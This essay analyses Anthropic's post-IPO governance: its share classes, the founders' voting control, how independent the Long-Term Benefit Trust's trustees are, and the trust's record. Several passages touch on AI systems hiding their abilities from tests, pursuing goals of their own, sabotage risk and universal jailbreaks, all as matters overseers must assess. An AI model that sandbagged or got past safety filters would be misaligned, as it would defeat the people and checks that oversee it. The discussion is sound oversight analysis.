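Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20, 2026, so the changes it made for the listing now apply. The trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. The co-founders gained a slim majority of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors can no longer win an ordinary stockholder vote against them. This helps protect the trust from investors who want quicker profits. But the founders include executives the trust is supposed to check, and Mowshowitz reports from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

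### From the first filing to the sale

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on June 1 (Fortune, 2026), made the S-1 public on October 26, and then amended it three times. The early November version added third-quarter results and new text about AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

In the last version of its filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more, bringing the total to 1,127 million, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed.

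It is unclear whether Anthropic published the Trust Agreement as part of the listing. The company attached 33 exhibits to the S-1. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) highlights financing terms with suppliers and an arrangement that lets Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The charter is easier to find, since Zinner cites the private company's version from an exhibit to the first amendment to the S-1. But if loops was right that the stockholder override was in the Trust Agreement, the charter alone won't show how secure the trust is.

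### What each class of stock can vote on

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, including the election of three directors. All Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
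| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | General matters, including the election of three directors. The single share has 50.1% of the votes | No |

The founders' 50.1% does not help them elect the Class T directors. The founders could re-elect Daniela Amodei to the board even if every other stockholder voted against her. But neither they nor the public would have a vote on Reed Hastings's seat, because it belongs to the trust. Popular AI (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' and the trust's powers should not be added together as if they were shares of one vote.

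Class N shares usually become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so buyers of Amazon's stake would get votes that Amazon never had. This would spread the 49.9% of the vote over more shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

The public bought very little influence. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic gave its Public Benefit Fund about 847 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of all its stock, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Excluding the shares held by the fund, Amazon and Google, at most about 11.4 billion can be Class A. The 1,127 million shares in the public sale would then be about a tenth of Class A and carry about 5% of the general vote.

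The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. By the same rough calculation, these shares carry about another 7% of the general vote, so the founders together have about 57% if they all vote the same way.

### The co-founders' company

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its members are seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah and Tom Brown. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told Dina (2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*) that it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

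Anthropic justifies the arrangement in its draft filing by saying these people are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking existing stockholders to approve the founders' voting control.

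The members decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose Class A holders back a proposal by 60% to 40% while the founders are deadlocked. The Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass, as it would have without them.

New stock cannot dilute the 50.1%, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake. At the offer price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so a founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic stock and the same say over the Class F share.

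### How the founders and employees could overrule the trust

In his summary of the S-1, Mowshowitz names the two groups that can jointly overrule the trust, but doesn't give the majority each would need. One way the trust could lose its board majority is through the employee vote on its "designated" director. In his account of the final prospectus, Zinner also mentions an extra approval for one of the trust's four seats.

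Overruling the trust could also mean changing or ending its powers. The founders probably can't do this just by rewriting the charter. Under Delaware law, directors must approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and a class of stock generally gets its own vote on a change that would harm its special rights. The trust's directors could refuse to propose the amendment, and the trust could vote its Class T share against it. An override would therefore have to rely on terms the trust had accepted in advance.

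The required majority matters a great deal. The table shows what the founders would need under three possible thresholds if the override depended on the general vote. A separate employee vote could also be required.

| Majority needed in the general vote | Class A votes the founders would need | Class A votes that could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | Even all of them could not |
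| 75% | About 50% of Class A | Just over 50% of Class A |
| 85% | About 70% of Class A | Just over 30% of Class A |

The last row uses the old 85% figure. Before the listing, holders of just over 15% of the votes could prevent that threshold from being met. If Anthropic kept the same percentage and counted the Class F votes towards it, opponents other than the founders would need just over 30% of the votes in Class A, the stock that ordinary holders can vote. That would make it easier for the founders to overrule the trust.

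If the founders agreed to vote against an override, outside investors could not meet any of the three thresholds, because they could win at most 49.9% of the vote. But if the founders deadlocked, their votes would split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so investors could pass an override at the 85% threshold by winning 85% of Class A.

The new rule seems more likely to replace the old thresholds than to add to them. The old charter's second test depended partly on separate votes by holders of preferred stock. But all five classes in the S-1 are common stock, and private companies usually convert their preferred stock into common stock when they list, so Anthropic could hardly have kept that test unchanged. According to Mowshowitz, employees now have a role that investors used to have. A general-vote threshold like the old 85% could still have survived alongside the new rule.

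### Would employees protect the trust?

If the founders need the employees' agreement, the trust gains a safeguard. Employees know more about Anthropic's models than most investors do. In a dispute over safety, some will have seen the evidence, and they could refuse to support the founders if they thought the trustees were right.

Employees are not very independent, however. Executives hire and promote them and can dismiss them, and many employees own stock whose price would fall if the trust's directors held back an important model. An employee might also hesitate to vote against a chief executive who had just asked for support. A secret ballot would help. So would a rule that only people who had worked at Anthropic for a year could vote, because the company could not then change the result by hiring.

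On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic says only that Class E voting rights cover "certain limited matters". Popular AI calls these matters "specified protections". Both descriptions suggest that employees can vote on changes to the company's governance but not on whether to release a particular model.

### What happens as founders leave

The Founder LLC can keep its majority for a long time, but fewer people may come to control it. Four members must agree when there are seven, three when there are five, and two when there are three. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, were among the last three, they could control most of the general vote without anyone else's support.

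The Class F share ends once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the whole general vote, which includes electing three directors. The trust would still elect the other four, because its Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although he thinks it looks more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

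The founders' departure would also remove the 50.1% block that protects the trust from an investor campaign. The outcome of such a campaign would then depend on how the override rule applies to a company without Class F stock. If employees kept a veto, they could still stop the investors. If the rule required only a supermajority of Class A, the trustees would gain power over management but also become more exposed to the stock market.

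### The case for founder control and the case against

Public investors may put more pressure on Anthropic than its early backers did. The company now reports financial results every quarter, and anyone can buy its stock, whether or not they care about its mission. According to Popular AI, founder control could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. It could also protect the trust, because a hedge fund that bought every Class A share on the market still could not outvote the founders and would have little to gain from campaigning to abolish the trust.

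The founders and the trust would also have to agree before anyone could buy the company in a merger. Delaware law requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger. Suppose a larger company offered twice the market price and planned to drop the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust's directors could refuse the offer if they held a majority of the board, and the founders could vote it down even if the directors accepted it.

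This protection is much weaker when the trustees disagree with the founders. Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish each have a vote in the Founder LLC. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Kaplan was taking over from McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. If the trust's directors stopped a release that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved, people involved in that approval could help decide whether the trust kept its powers.

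Popular AI raises a broader objection, that a small group's views on safety, access and acceptable use could shape Claude for years. The trust exists for the cases where the founders' judgement is wrong, even though they may well have better judgement on these questions than the average stockholder.

Fried's defence of the override also needs revising, because he and Reiter wrote before the new share classes, when the trustees had reason to fear investors. Under the new structure they have more reason to fear the founders. This structure still addresses Fried's concern that trustees might wreck the company, since the founders would lose billions of dollars if that happened. But it makes the trustees more likely to give way in a dispute with management, when an outside check matters most.

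Anthropic could reduce the conflict without giving up founder control. For example, the Founder LLC could bar the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer from voting on an override that followed a dispute about their own safety decision. If both were members, a vote by three of the remaining five would decide the matter.

### What investors learned and how they reacted

Anthropic warns buyers in its S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. It presents its "novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the cover and devotes a group of risk factors to it. It therefore treats the structure, including the trust, as something that could hurt investors' returns.

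The company also tells investors that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI, which says they work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. That should reassure investors who fear that trustees will interfere with products, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hoped they would intervene before a dangerous launch.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger from AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. The Responsible Scaling Policy treats automated research as a source of catastrophic risk. If the trust's directors tried to slow that research, they would be holding back the plan investors had just funded.

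Investors did not seem to mind the structure much. They paid more than Anthropic's proposed price range and bought more shares than it had planned to sell. The offering came to nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to seven companies, according to Zinner. The price might have been even higher with ordinary voting rights.

Unequal voting rights are also common enough that investors may have grown used to them. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not have caused the better returns, because founders with the most promising companies can most easily demand it. Ritter's figures also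 provide little evidence about a trust that elects most of the board, the more unusual part of Anthropic's design.

Frazier (2026) discussed the S-1 with the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare. In a 2020 paper with Lucian Bebchuk, Tallarita argued that corporate leaders have strong incentives not to help other groups at stockholders' expense. The trust partly meets that objection because the directors it elects do not need investors' votes to keep their seats. The objection still applies to the directors the founders elect, because the founders have so much of their own wealth in the company.

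The listing also made it easier for stockholders to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Under Delaware law, bringing such a case against an unlisted public benefit corporation requires at least 2% of its shares, which for Anthropic would be about $28 billion of stock at the offer price. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A charity worried about AI could now buy that much and go to court if the board ignored the public's interests, although the law gives directors wide discretion in balancing the two. Investors who thought the trust's directors had given up too much profit could bring the same kind of case.

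## How independent are the trustees?

The trustees have almost no direct financial interest in Anthropic, but they are less independent of it in other ways. They consult the company when they choose new trustees, and they rely on it for nearly everything they know about its models. One trustee left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. None of the four trustees in office that October had made a career in AI safety.

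In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that the point of the trust is to be able to act against people with enormous incentives to get their way, which he thought would be hard even if everyone who designed the trust meant well. Besides holding no shares, trustees need to be chosen without the executives' influence, secure enough in their seats to make unpopular decisions, and able to find out when the company is wrong.

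### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Served | Background | Why they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | From 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | AI safety researcher and founder of the Alignment Research Center | To join the US government's AI Safety Institute |
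| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the global health charity Evidence Action | Term ended |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Term ended |
| Richard Fontaine | From June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice and head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | To become an Anthropic executive |
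| Ben Bernanke | From July 2026 | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | |
| Chris Stubbs | From October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | |

Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, so reports from before and after that month list different trustees. In July, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) listed four, including Cuéllar, and a September report named three, both accurate when published. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs then filled one of two empty seats and that the other was still open on October 21.

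The trust has five seats but has not had five trustees since December 2023. In the 37 months between its public launch in September 2023 and Stubbs's arrival, it had only three trustees for about 22 months. During the longest of these periods, from April 2024 to June 2025, it went 14 months without adding anyone, although Anthropic's board had found all five original trustees in a year. A careful search takes time, and a good candidate may have conflicts of interest to clear up before starting.

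These vacancies leave fewer people to read the company's reports and also concentrate the trust's power. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have elected or removed a director at any time during those 22 months.

### Pay and other money

The trustees, who own no stock, are "compensated only for their time and service", as Anthropic wrote when Bernanke joined. The announcement did not give an amount or identify who pays. The money presumably comes from Anthropic, because the trust's single share has no economic rights and earns nothing.

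A fee that doesn't depend on the company's results is a much smaller problem than stock would be. The trustees would gain nothing from a hasty launch, and ordinary directors also take fees from the companies they oversee. A large fee could still make a trustee reluctant to lose the seat, especially if the trustee had given up another job to serve.

The ban on equity doesn't cover gifts to the organisations the trustees work for. Kahn reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the trust, held shares worth about $70 billion at the offer price and will donate to philanthropic organisations. The co-founders' promised donations would be worth more than $100 billion at the same price.

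All four trustees work at organizations that raise donations: a health charity, two think tanks and a university. Any of these might hope for a grant from the fund or the founders, and the amount available depends on Anthropic's share price. This conflict of interest is possible but not documented. Anthropic could largely remove it by promising that neither the fund nor the founders will give to a trustee's employer during the trustee's term or for a few years afterwards.

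### The trustee who joined the company

When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to the trust in January, he was due to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. On August 4, Anthropic instead named him its first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions persist* (Dastin, 2026). *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy as Trump tensions escalate* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic as dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. As a former judge who had served three presidential administrations, Cuéllar was an obvious candidate for the job.

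But he had just spent more than six months overseeing the executives who were now his colleagues. During that time the board had to consult the trust on five new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, including the February rewrite. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a good reason not to annoy its leaders.

There is no evidence that the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and he left the trust when he took the job. It isn't clear when he and Anthropic began to discuss it, or whether the Trust Agreement requires any gap between the two roles. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave would remove that incentive for future trustees. It would also prevent the company from hiring some good people, and perhaps deter a few candidates for the trust.

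His move gives the trustees a former colleague among the executives who knows the trust's purpose and the trustees' concerns. That could help them get those concerns heard, but it doesn't make them any more independent.

### How the trustees choose successors

When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". This could mean that the trustees tell Anthropic's executives their choice shortly before it becomes public, or that they drop any candidate the executives dislike. The Trust Agreement could also contain further rules about how trustees are chosen, according to loops.

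Fontaine said that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, among others, had made clear that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously. A sensible candidate would want to meet the people running the company, but such meetings also let the executives assess someone who will help choose the directors who supervise them.

The trustees can elect a person the executives oppose, so this kind of influence falls short of control. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have ever wanted to. The public record would look the same if they had considered a harsh critic of the company and backed down after an executive privately objected.

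The trustees could avoid this by keeping their candidates' names from the executives until they had decided. They might then miss a conflict of interest that the executives know about. A milder rule would let Anthropic comment in writing on a shortlist and require the trustees to disclose afterwards whether they had elected anyone over its objections.

Shah is the only original trustee left, so he has been in office for every election since 2023. He probably knows more about Anthropic than any other outsider on the trust, and newer trustees may rely heavily on his judgement. Cuéllar was one of three trustees in office when the trust elected Bernanke, less than four weeks before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job.

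### One-year terms

Only the other trustees decide whether to re-elect a colleague, so Anthropic cannot get rid of a troublesome trustee just by refusing to renew the term. Stockholders could still put pressure on the trust as a whole through their override.

Pressure on an individual trustee is more likely to come from the other trustees. Suppose the trust has three members, and one keeps demanding more evidence about a model while the other two think the company has answered well enough. If a majority is enough for re-election, those two could vote the third out within a year without the company asking them to, and they might tell themselves they only wanted someone easier to work with.

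Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment quoted Shah praising his independence at the Federal Reserve. Fed governors can serve for 14 years, partly so that politicians cannot easily punish them for unpopular decisions on interest rates. Trustees have much shorter terms, so one who makes an unpopular decision about a model comes up for re-election within a year.

Losing their seats would hurt the trustees much less than losing a job hurts most people. All four have senior positions or established reputations elsewhere, and none needs the trust for a career. That may protect their independence better than a longer term would, although their other work also limits the time they can give the trust.

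Short terms also make departures hard to interpret. In January 2026, Anthropic announced only that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Both praised the company's leaders, and Robinson said he was impressed by how well their commitment to safety had lasted as Anthropic grew. Nothing suggests a dispute, but the announcement doesn't show whether they chose to leave or their colleagues declined to re-elect them, which the trust could disclose.

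### Stubbs, Bernanke and their links to Anthropic

Before he became a trustee, Stubbs was senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped its members get access to Claude and other leading models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The faculty's dean announced on October 1 that Stubbs was leaving the adviser role, less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee. Stubbs's successor as adviser had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

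Harvard, Stubbs's employer, pays for AI models, so Anthropic is not paying a trustee's employer here. Someone who has negotiated for a large customer may also be a more demanding overseer. But Stubbs sits on the faculty's committee on generative AI, where he could face decisions about the company he helps oversee. He could address this by sitting out any decision about which models to buy.

Cuéllar, an Anthropic executive, also helps to govern the university that employs one of Anthropic's trustees. He has been a member of the Harvard Corporation, Harvard's highest governing body, since 2019. He is very unlikely to threaten a senior professor over an AI model, but a company designing an independent body from scratch would normally avoid such an overlap, or at least disclose it.

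The Harvard Crimson reports that Stubbs declined to comment and directed all inquiries to Anthropic. This is an odd arrangement for a body that is supposed to be separate from the company, though many people on company boards would do the same.

Bernanke's position is different because he has also agreed to help with some of Anthropic's work, which the company said would include "lend[ing] his insight to our economic research". He is very well qualified for this, and the research has little to do with deciding whether a model is safe to release. But people find it harder to criticise work they have contributed to, and he will get to know some of the staff as colleagues. The trust would be more clearly independent if its members advised Anthropic only as trustees.

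### From AI safety to law and economics

In 2023 the trustees included Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. The trust also had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Robinson ran one of the movement's main organisations. Since then, the trustees have elected experts in national security, law, economics and physics. The trust has had no AI safety specialist since April 2024, and the last trustee from an effective altruist organisation left in January 2026.

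Cuéllar came closest to filling the gap. He had co-led a California working group on advanced AI models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research. His experience was in AI policy, though, and he was a trustee for less than seven months.

Five days after announcing Stubbs's appointment, Anthropic filed an S-1 whose cover still describes the trust as "intended to operate" with trustees who have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of the trustees then in office came from AI safety, so the description matched the original plan better than it matched the trust's membership at the time.

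Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems right if he means that the trustees are good at choosing directors, running institutions and handling a crisis, but have little experience of the technical problems that might cause one. Their lack of technical experience matters more because the trust has also elected directors who lack it.

Critics sometimes understate the case for trustees with broader expertise. When Cuéllar joined, Shah argued that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between countries, and that the trust needed people who understood this. Anthropic has also argued that AI will affect global health, international security and democratic institutions as well as technology and business. A trust of five machine learning researchers would be badly prepared for a government demand to hand over a model, or for a sudden collapse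 in employment.

The current trustees' backgrounds are also more relevant to Risk Reports than they first appear:

- Shah runs an organisation that works on disease, which should help him judge what a biological attack would do to a weak health system.
- Fontaine can question claims about what foreign governments might steal, or how quickly a rival country might catch up. Both could matter a great deal if Anthropic asked the trustees to approve a marginal risk analysis.
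- Bernanke saw in 2008 how badly large institutions could misjudge their own risks. Whether AI has doubled the pace of research is also partly a question about productivity, which economists are used to measuring.
- Stubbs helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists expected. He is used to asking whether a surprising result comes from the world or from the instrument.

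Kahn adds that Stubbs belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Stubbs has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question. Anthropic's own testers face a similar problem, so he may be the most useful of the four on technical evidence.

The shift has arguably also made the trust more independent. AI safety is a small field, and many of its specialists have worked for AI companies or have close friends who do. Some of Anthropic's early investors came from the same circles. A retired central banker is less likely to share the assumptions of people in those circles or care what they think of him.

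An overseer who doesn't share the company's assumptions still has to recognise when one of them is wrong. Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs can probably judge whether an argument is coherent, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a test for deception in an AI model works. One specialist among the five trustees would have kept most of the benefits of a broader group, and the trust could have elected one in any of the elections it has held since Christiano left.

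### Reading a Risk Report without specialist staff

Even a trustee with another job could manage to read the 186-page August Risk Report, which would take a little over nine hours at three minutes a page. It is harder for the trustee to decide whether to believe the report.

Suppose a report concludes that a model is not hiding its abilities, because Anthropic looked for signs of this and found none. A trustee with no technical training can ask good questions, such as whether the tests would have caught a model that was hiding something, whether anyone on the staff disagreed with the conclusion, and what result would have changed it.

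The staff might reply that they had deliberately trained another model to hide its abilities, and that their tests caught it. This is useful evidence, but a model trained to hide its abilities may do so clumsily, or in a way the tests happen to detect. One that learned to do it by itself might be much harder to catch. A specialist would know to ask how similar the two cases are, and could probably tell a good answer from a merely confident one. A trustee without that background would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

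Even without specialist knowledge, a persistent trustee could catch many problems by comparing successive reports and following up on the staff's criticisms. But such a trustee is likely to miss a test that Anthropic should have run and didn't, because nothing in the report would show that it was missing.

It isn't clear how much help the trustees have. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees mention no staff, lawyers or technical advisers who work for the trust, but Fontaine mentioned talking to "the LTBT team" before he joined, which might mean employees or just the other trustees. The trustees' right to request resources from Anthropic could presumably cover advisers.

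Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust's internal rules are meant to preserve "a degree of independence" for the trustees alongside a close working relationship with the company. Working closely with the company can give the trustees better information than a hostile relationship would. In a serious dispute, though, they would need their own lawyer to tell them what the Trust Agreement allows, because the lawyers who designed it represented Anthropic.

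Cost is not a good reason to go without specialist staff. Five experts at $1 million a year each would cost $5 million a year. Anthropic took in that much in about 40 minutes, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

Who employs the advisers would matter more. Anthropic could ask one of its alignment researchers to brief the trustees every month, and that person would know where to look for problems. But a researcher who owns Anthropic stock, and whose manager decides on promotions, would find it hard to tell the trustees that the manager is wrong. An adviser who owned no stock and whom only the trust could dismiss would be much freer to say so. External reviewers can offer some of the same expertise, but they look at one report at a time, while a permanent adviser could follow a model from training to release.

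The trustees could also elect an AI safety specialist to the seat that was still empty in October and pay that person to do the job full time. At least one trustee could then read a Risk Report closely, talk to the staff who wrote it, and explain to the other four what was missing.

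## What has the trust done so far?

Little of the trust's work is public apart from its choices of directors and new trustees. Anthropic's policy entitles the trustees to advise on changes and to receive the company's risk assessments, but nobody has to publish their responses. In one case, trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The record below includes no case in which they refused an approval or removed a director.

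| Date | Decision or event | The trust's formal role | What is known of its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Advice before the board votes | No mention in Anthropic's change log |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy | Advice before the board votes | No mention in the change log |
| Between the Risk Reports of February and August 2026 | Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview | No vote | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
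| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic gives the trust new powers | Advice before the board votes | Unclear who proposed the powers |
| July 30, 2026 | Anthropic discloses that its models entered real computer systems | Regular briefings on testing | Unclear |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic publishes its second Risk Report | Receives the report after executives approve it | No request for an external review, according to thezvi |
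| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Regular briefings on training | Unclear |

### The security standard of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. The standard, part of the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, was meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a capable government. According to Anthropic, a revised footnote now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, the company activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

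Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a single trick that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also looks bad, because when a company narrows a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders will suspect that it could not meet the old one.

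The trustees could have raised both points, since the board had to consult them before approving the change. But the trust had only three members at the time, none of them a security specialist. Richard Fontaine, who knew much more about foreign spies, did not join until June. The trust also had at most two directors on the board. Even if the trustees objected, they could not have blocked the change. Anthropic gave its reasons for the change in its log but did not mention the trustees' advice there.

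### The trust's part in the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had already backed away from fixed rules in several smaller ways before February 24, 2026, when it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. In March 2025, for example, it dropped a promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, saying that dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat levels.

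The old rules were also getting harder to apply. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, because it had promised one when it launched the previous model.

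The trustees could have concluded from this that Anthropic was right to replace a threshold nobody could measure. Or they could have concluded that the company was dropping a rule just as it was about to apply, and asked for a replacement that would bind the company just as tightly.

Only three trustees were in office to give that advice, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had joined in January. The document was long and Anthropic had probably been drafting it for some time, so he would have had only weeks to form a view of it. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had also left in January, so Neil Buddy Shah was the only one remaining of the three trustees who had seen the old policy operate since 2023.

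The trust could not have relied on the board to stop the rewrite either. The trust had elected two or three of the directors, depending on whether the vote came before or after Chris Liddell joined that month, and those directors could have tied the vote at best.

The rewrite did give the trustees a new right to approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described the new policy as creating "veto points" on big capability advances for the chief executive, the board and the trust, among others, but the policy's text gives the trustees much less power than that. He also saw little in the policy that would bind Anthropic, since the company could change the contents at any time.

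Nine weeks later, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the trustees regular briefings, the right to request external reviews and the right to approve the reviewers. This is the best circumstantial evidence that the trustees influenced the policy. They had just agreed to looser rules and might well have asked for something in return. But Anthropic could also have thought of these changes itself, or made them in response to public criticism of the rewrite.

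Anthropic sometimes discloses who prompted a revision. When it clarified two passages on April 2, it said that "readers" had pointed out the ambiguity. When it gave the trust new powers on April 29, it did not say who had prompted the change, though one sentence would have been enough to do so if the trustees had asked for them.

### The limited release of Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was a big improvement on Opus 4.6, equal to several ordinary releases by thezvi's estimate. It was also unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic reports that it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. Attackers can use such a model to break into computer systems, so limiting its release gave defenders a head start in using it to find and fix flaws.

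This was one of Anthropic's most important safety decisions of 2026, yet the Responsible Scaling Policy hardly covered it, since none of the policy's four thresholds is about hacking. thezvi found the same omission odd in the August Risk Report. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company had to deal with them in practice. The policy gave the trustees no vote on the release. They were also not due a report on the model at the time, because the release came between two Risk Reports.

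If trustees encouraged the limited release, as reported, they did so by giving advice. This fits Kahn's description of them as advising leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. Their encouragement would also mean that they pay attention to dangers the policy leaves out, which is to their credit.

It is harder to tell whether their advice changed anything. In October, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's examples of costly choices the company had made for safety included delaying Mythos. If Amodei already wanted to limit the release, the trustees were agreeing with him. Mowshowitz adds that other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic's decision in several of these cases, but he does not say whether Mythos was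 one of those cases.

The trustees' agreement can still help a chief executive who wants to hold back a profitable model, because he can cite it if he has to persuade colleagues and investors. But a check is supposed to restrain executives who want to go ahead. To count Mythos as an example, an outsider would need to know that at least some executives had favoured a wider release until the trustees spoke up.

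### What the Risk Reports gave the trustees to question

Anthropic sent the trustees two Risk Reports in 2026, as its policy required, but the trustees may never have had the chance to refuse either one. The August report raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. If Anthropic thinks the absolute risk is low, it has little need to make the marginal-risk argument that would give the trustees a vote.

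They had plenty to ask about. One of the ratings rose because Anthropic discovered that some of its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to the unfiltered models and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody at Anthropic would have seen a warning. The company admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

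For most of a year, a manager could honestly have told the trustees that the filters were working. The trustees depend on management for information, and management did not know about the problem. The trustees could have found it only by having someone check whether the filters were on for every group of users. Auditors do that kind of work, but most people reading a report would not think of it.

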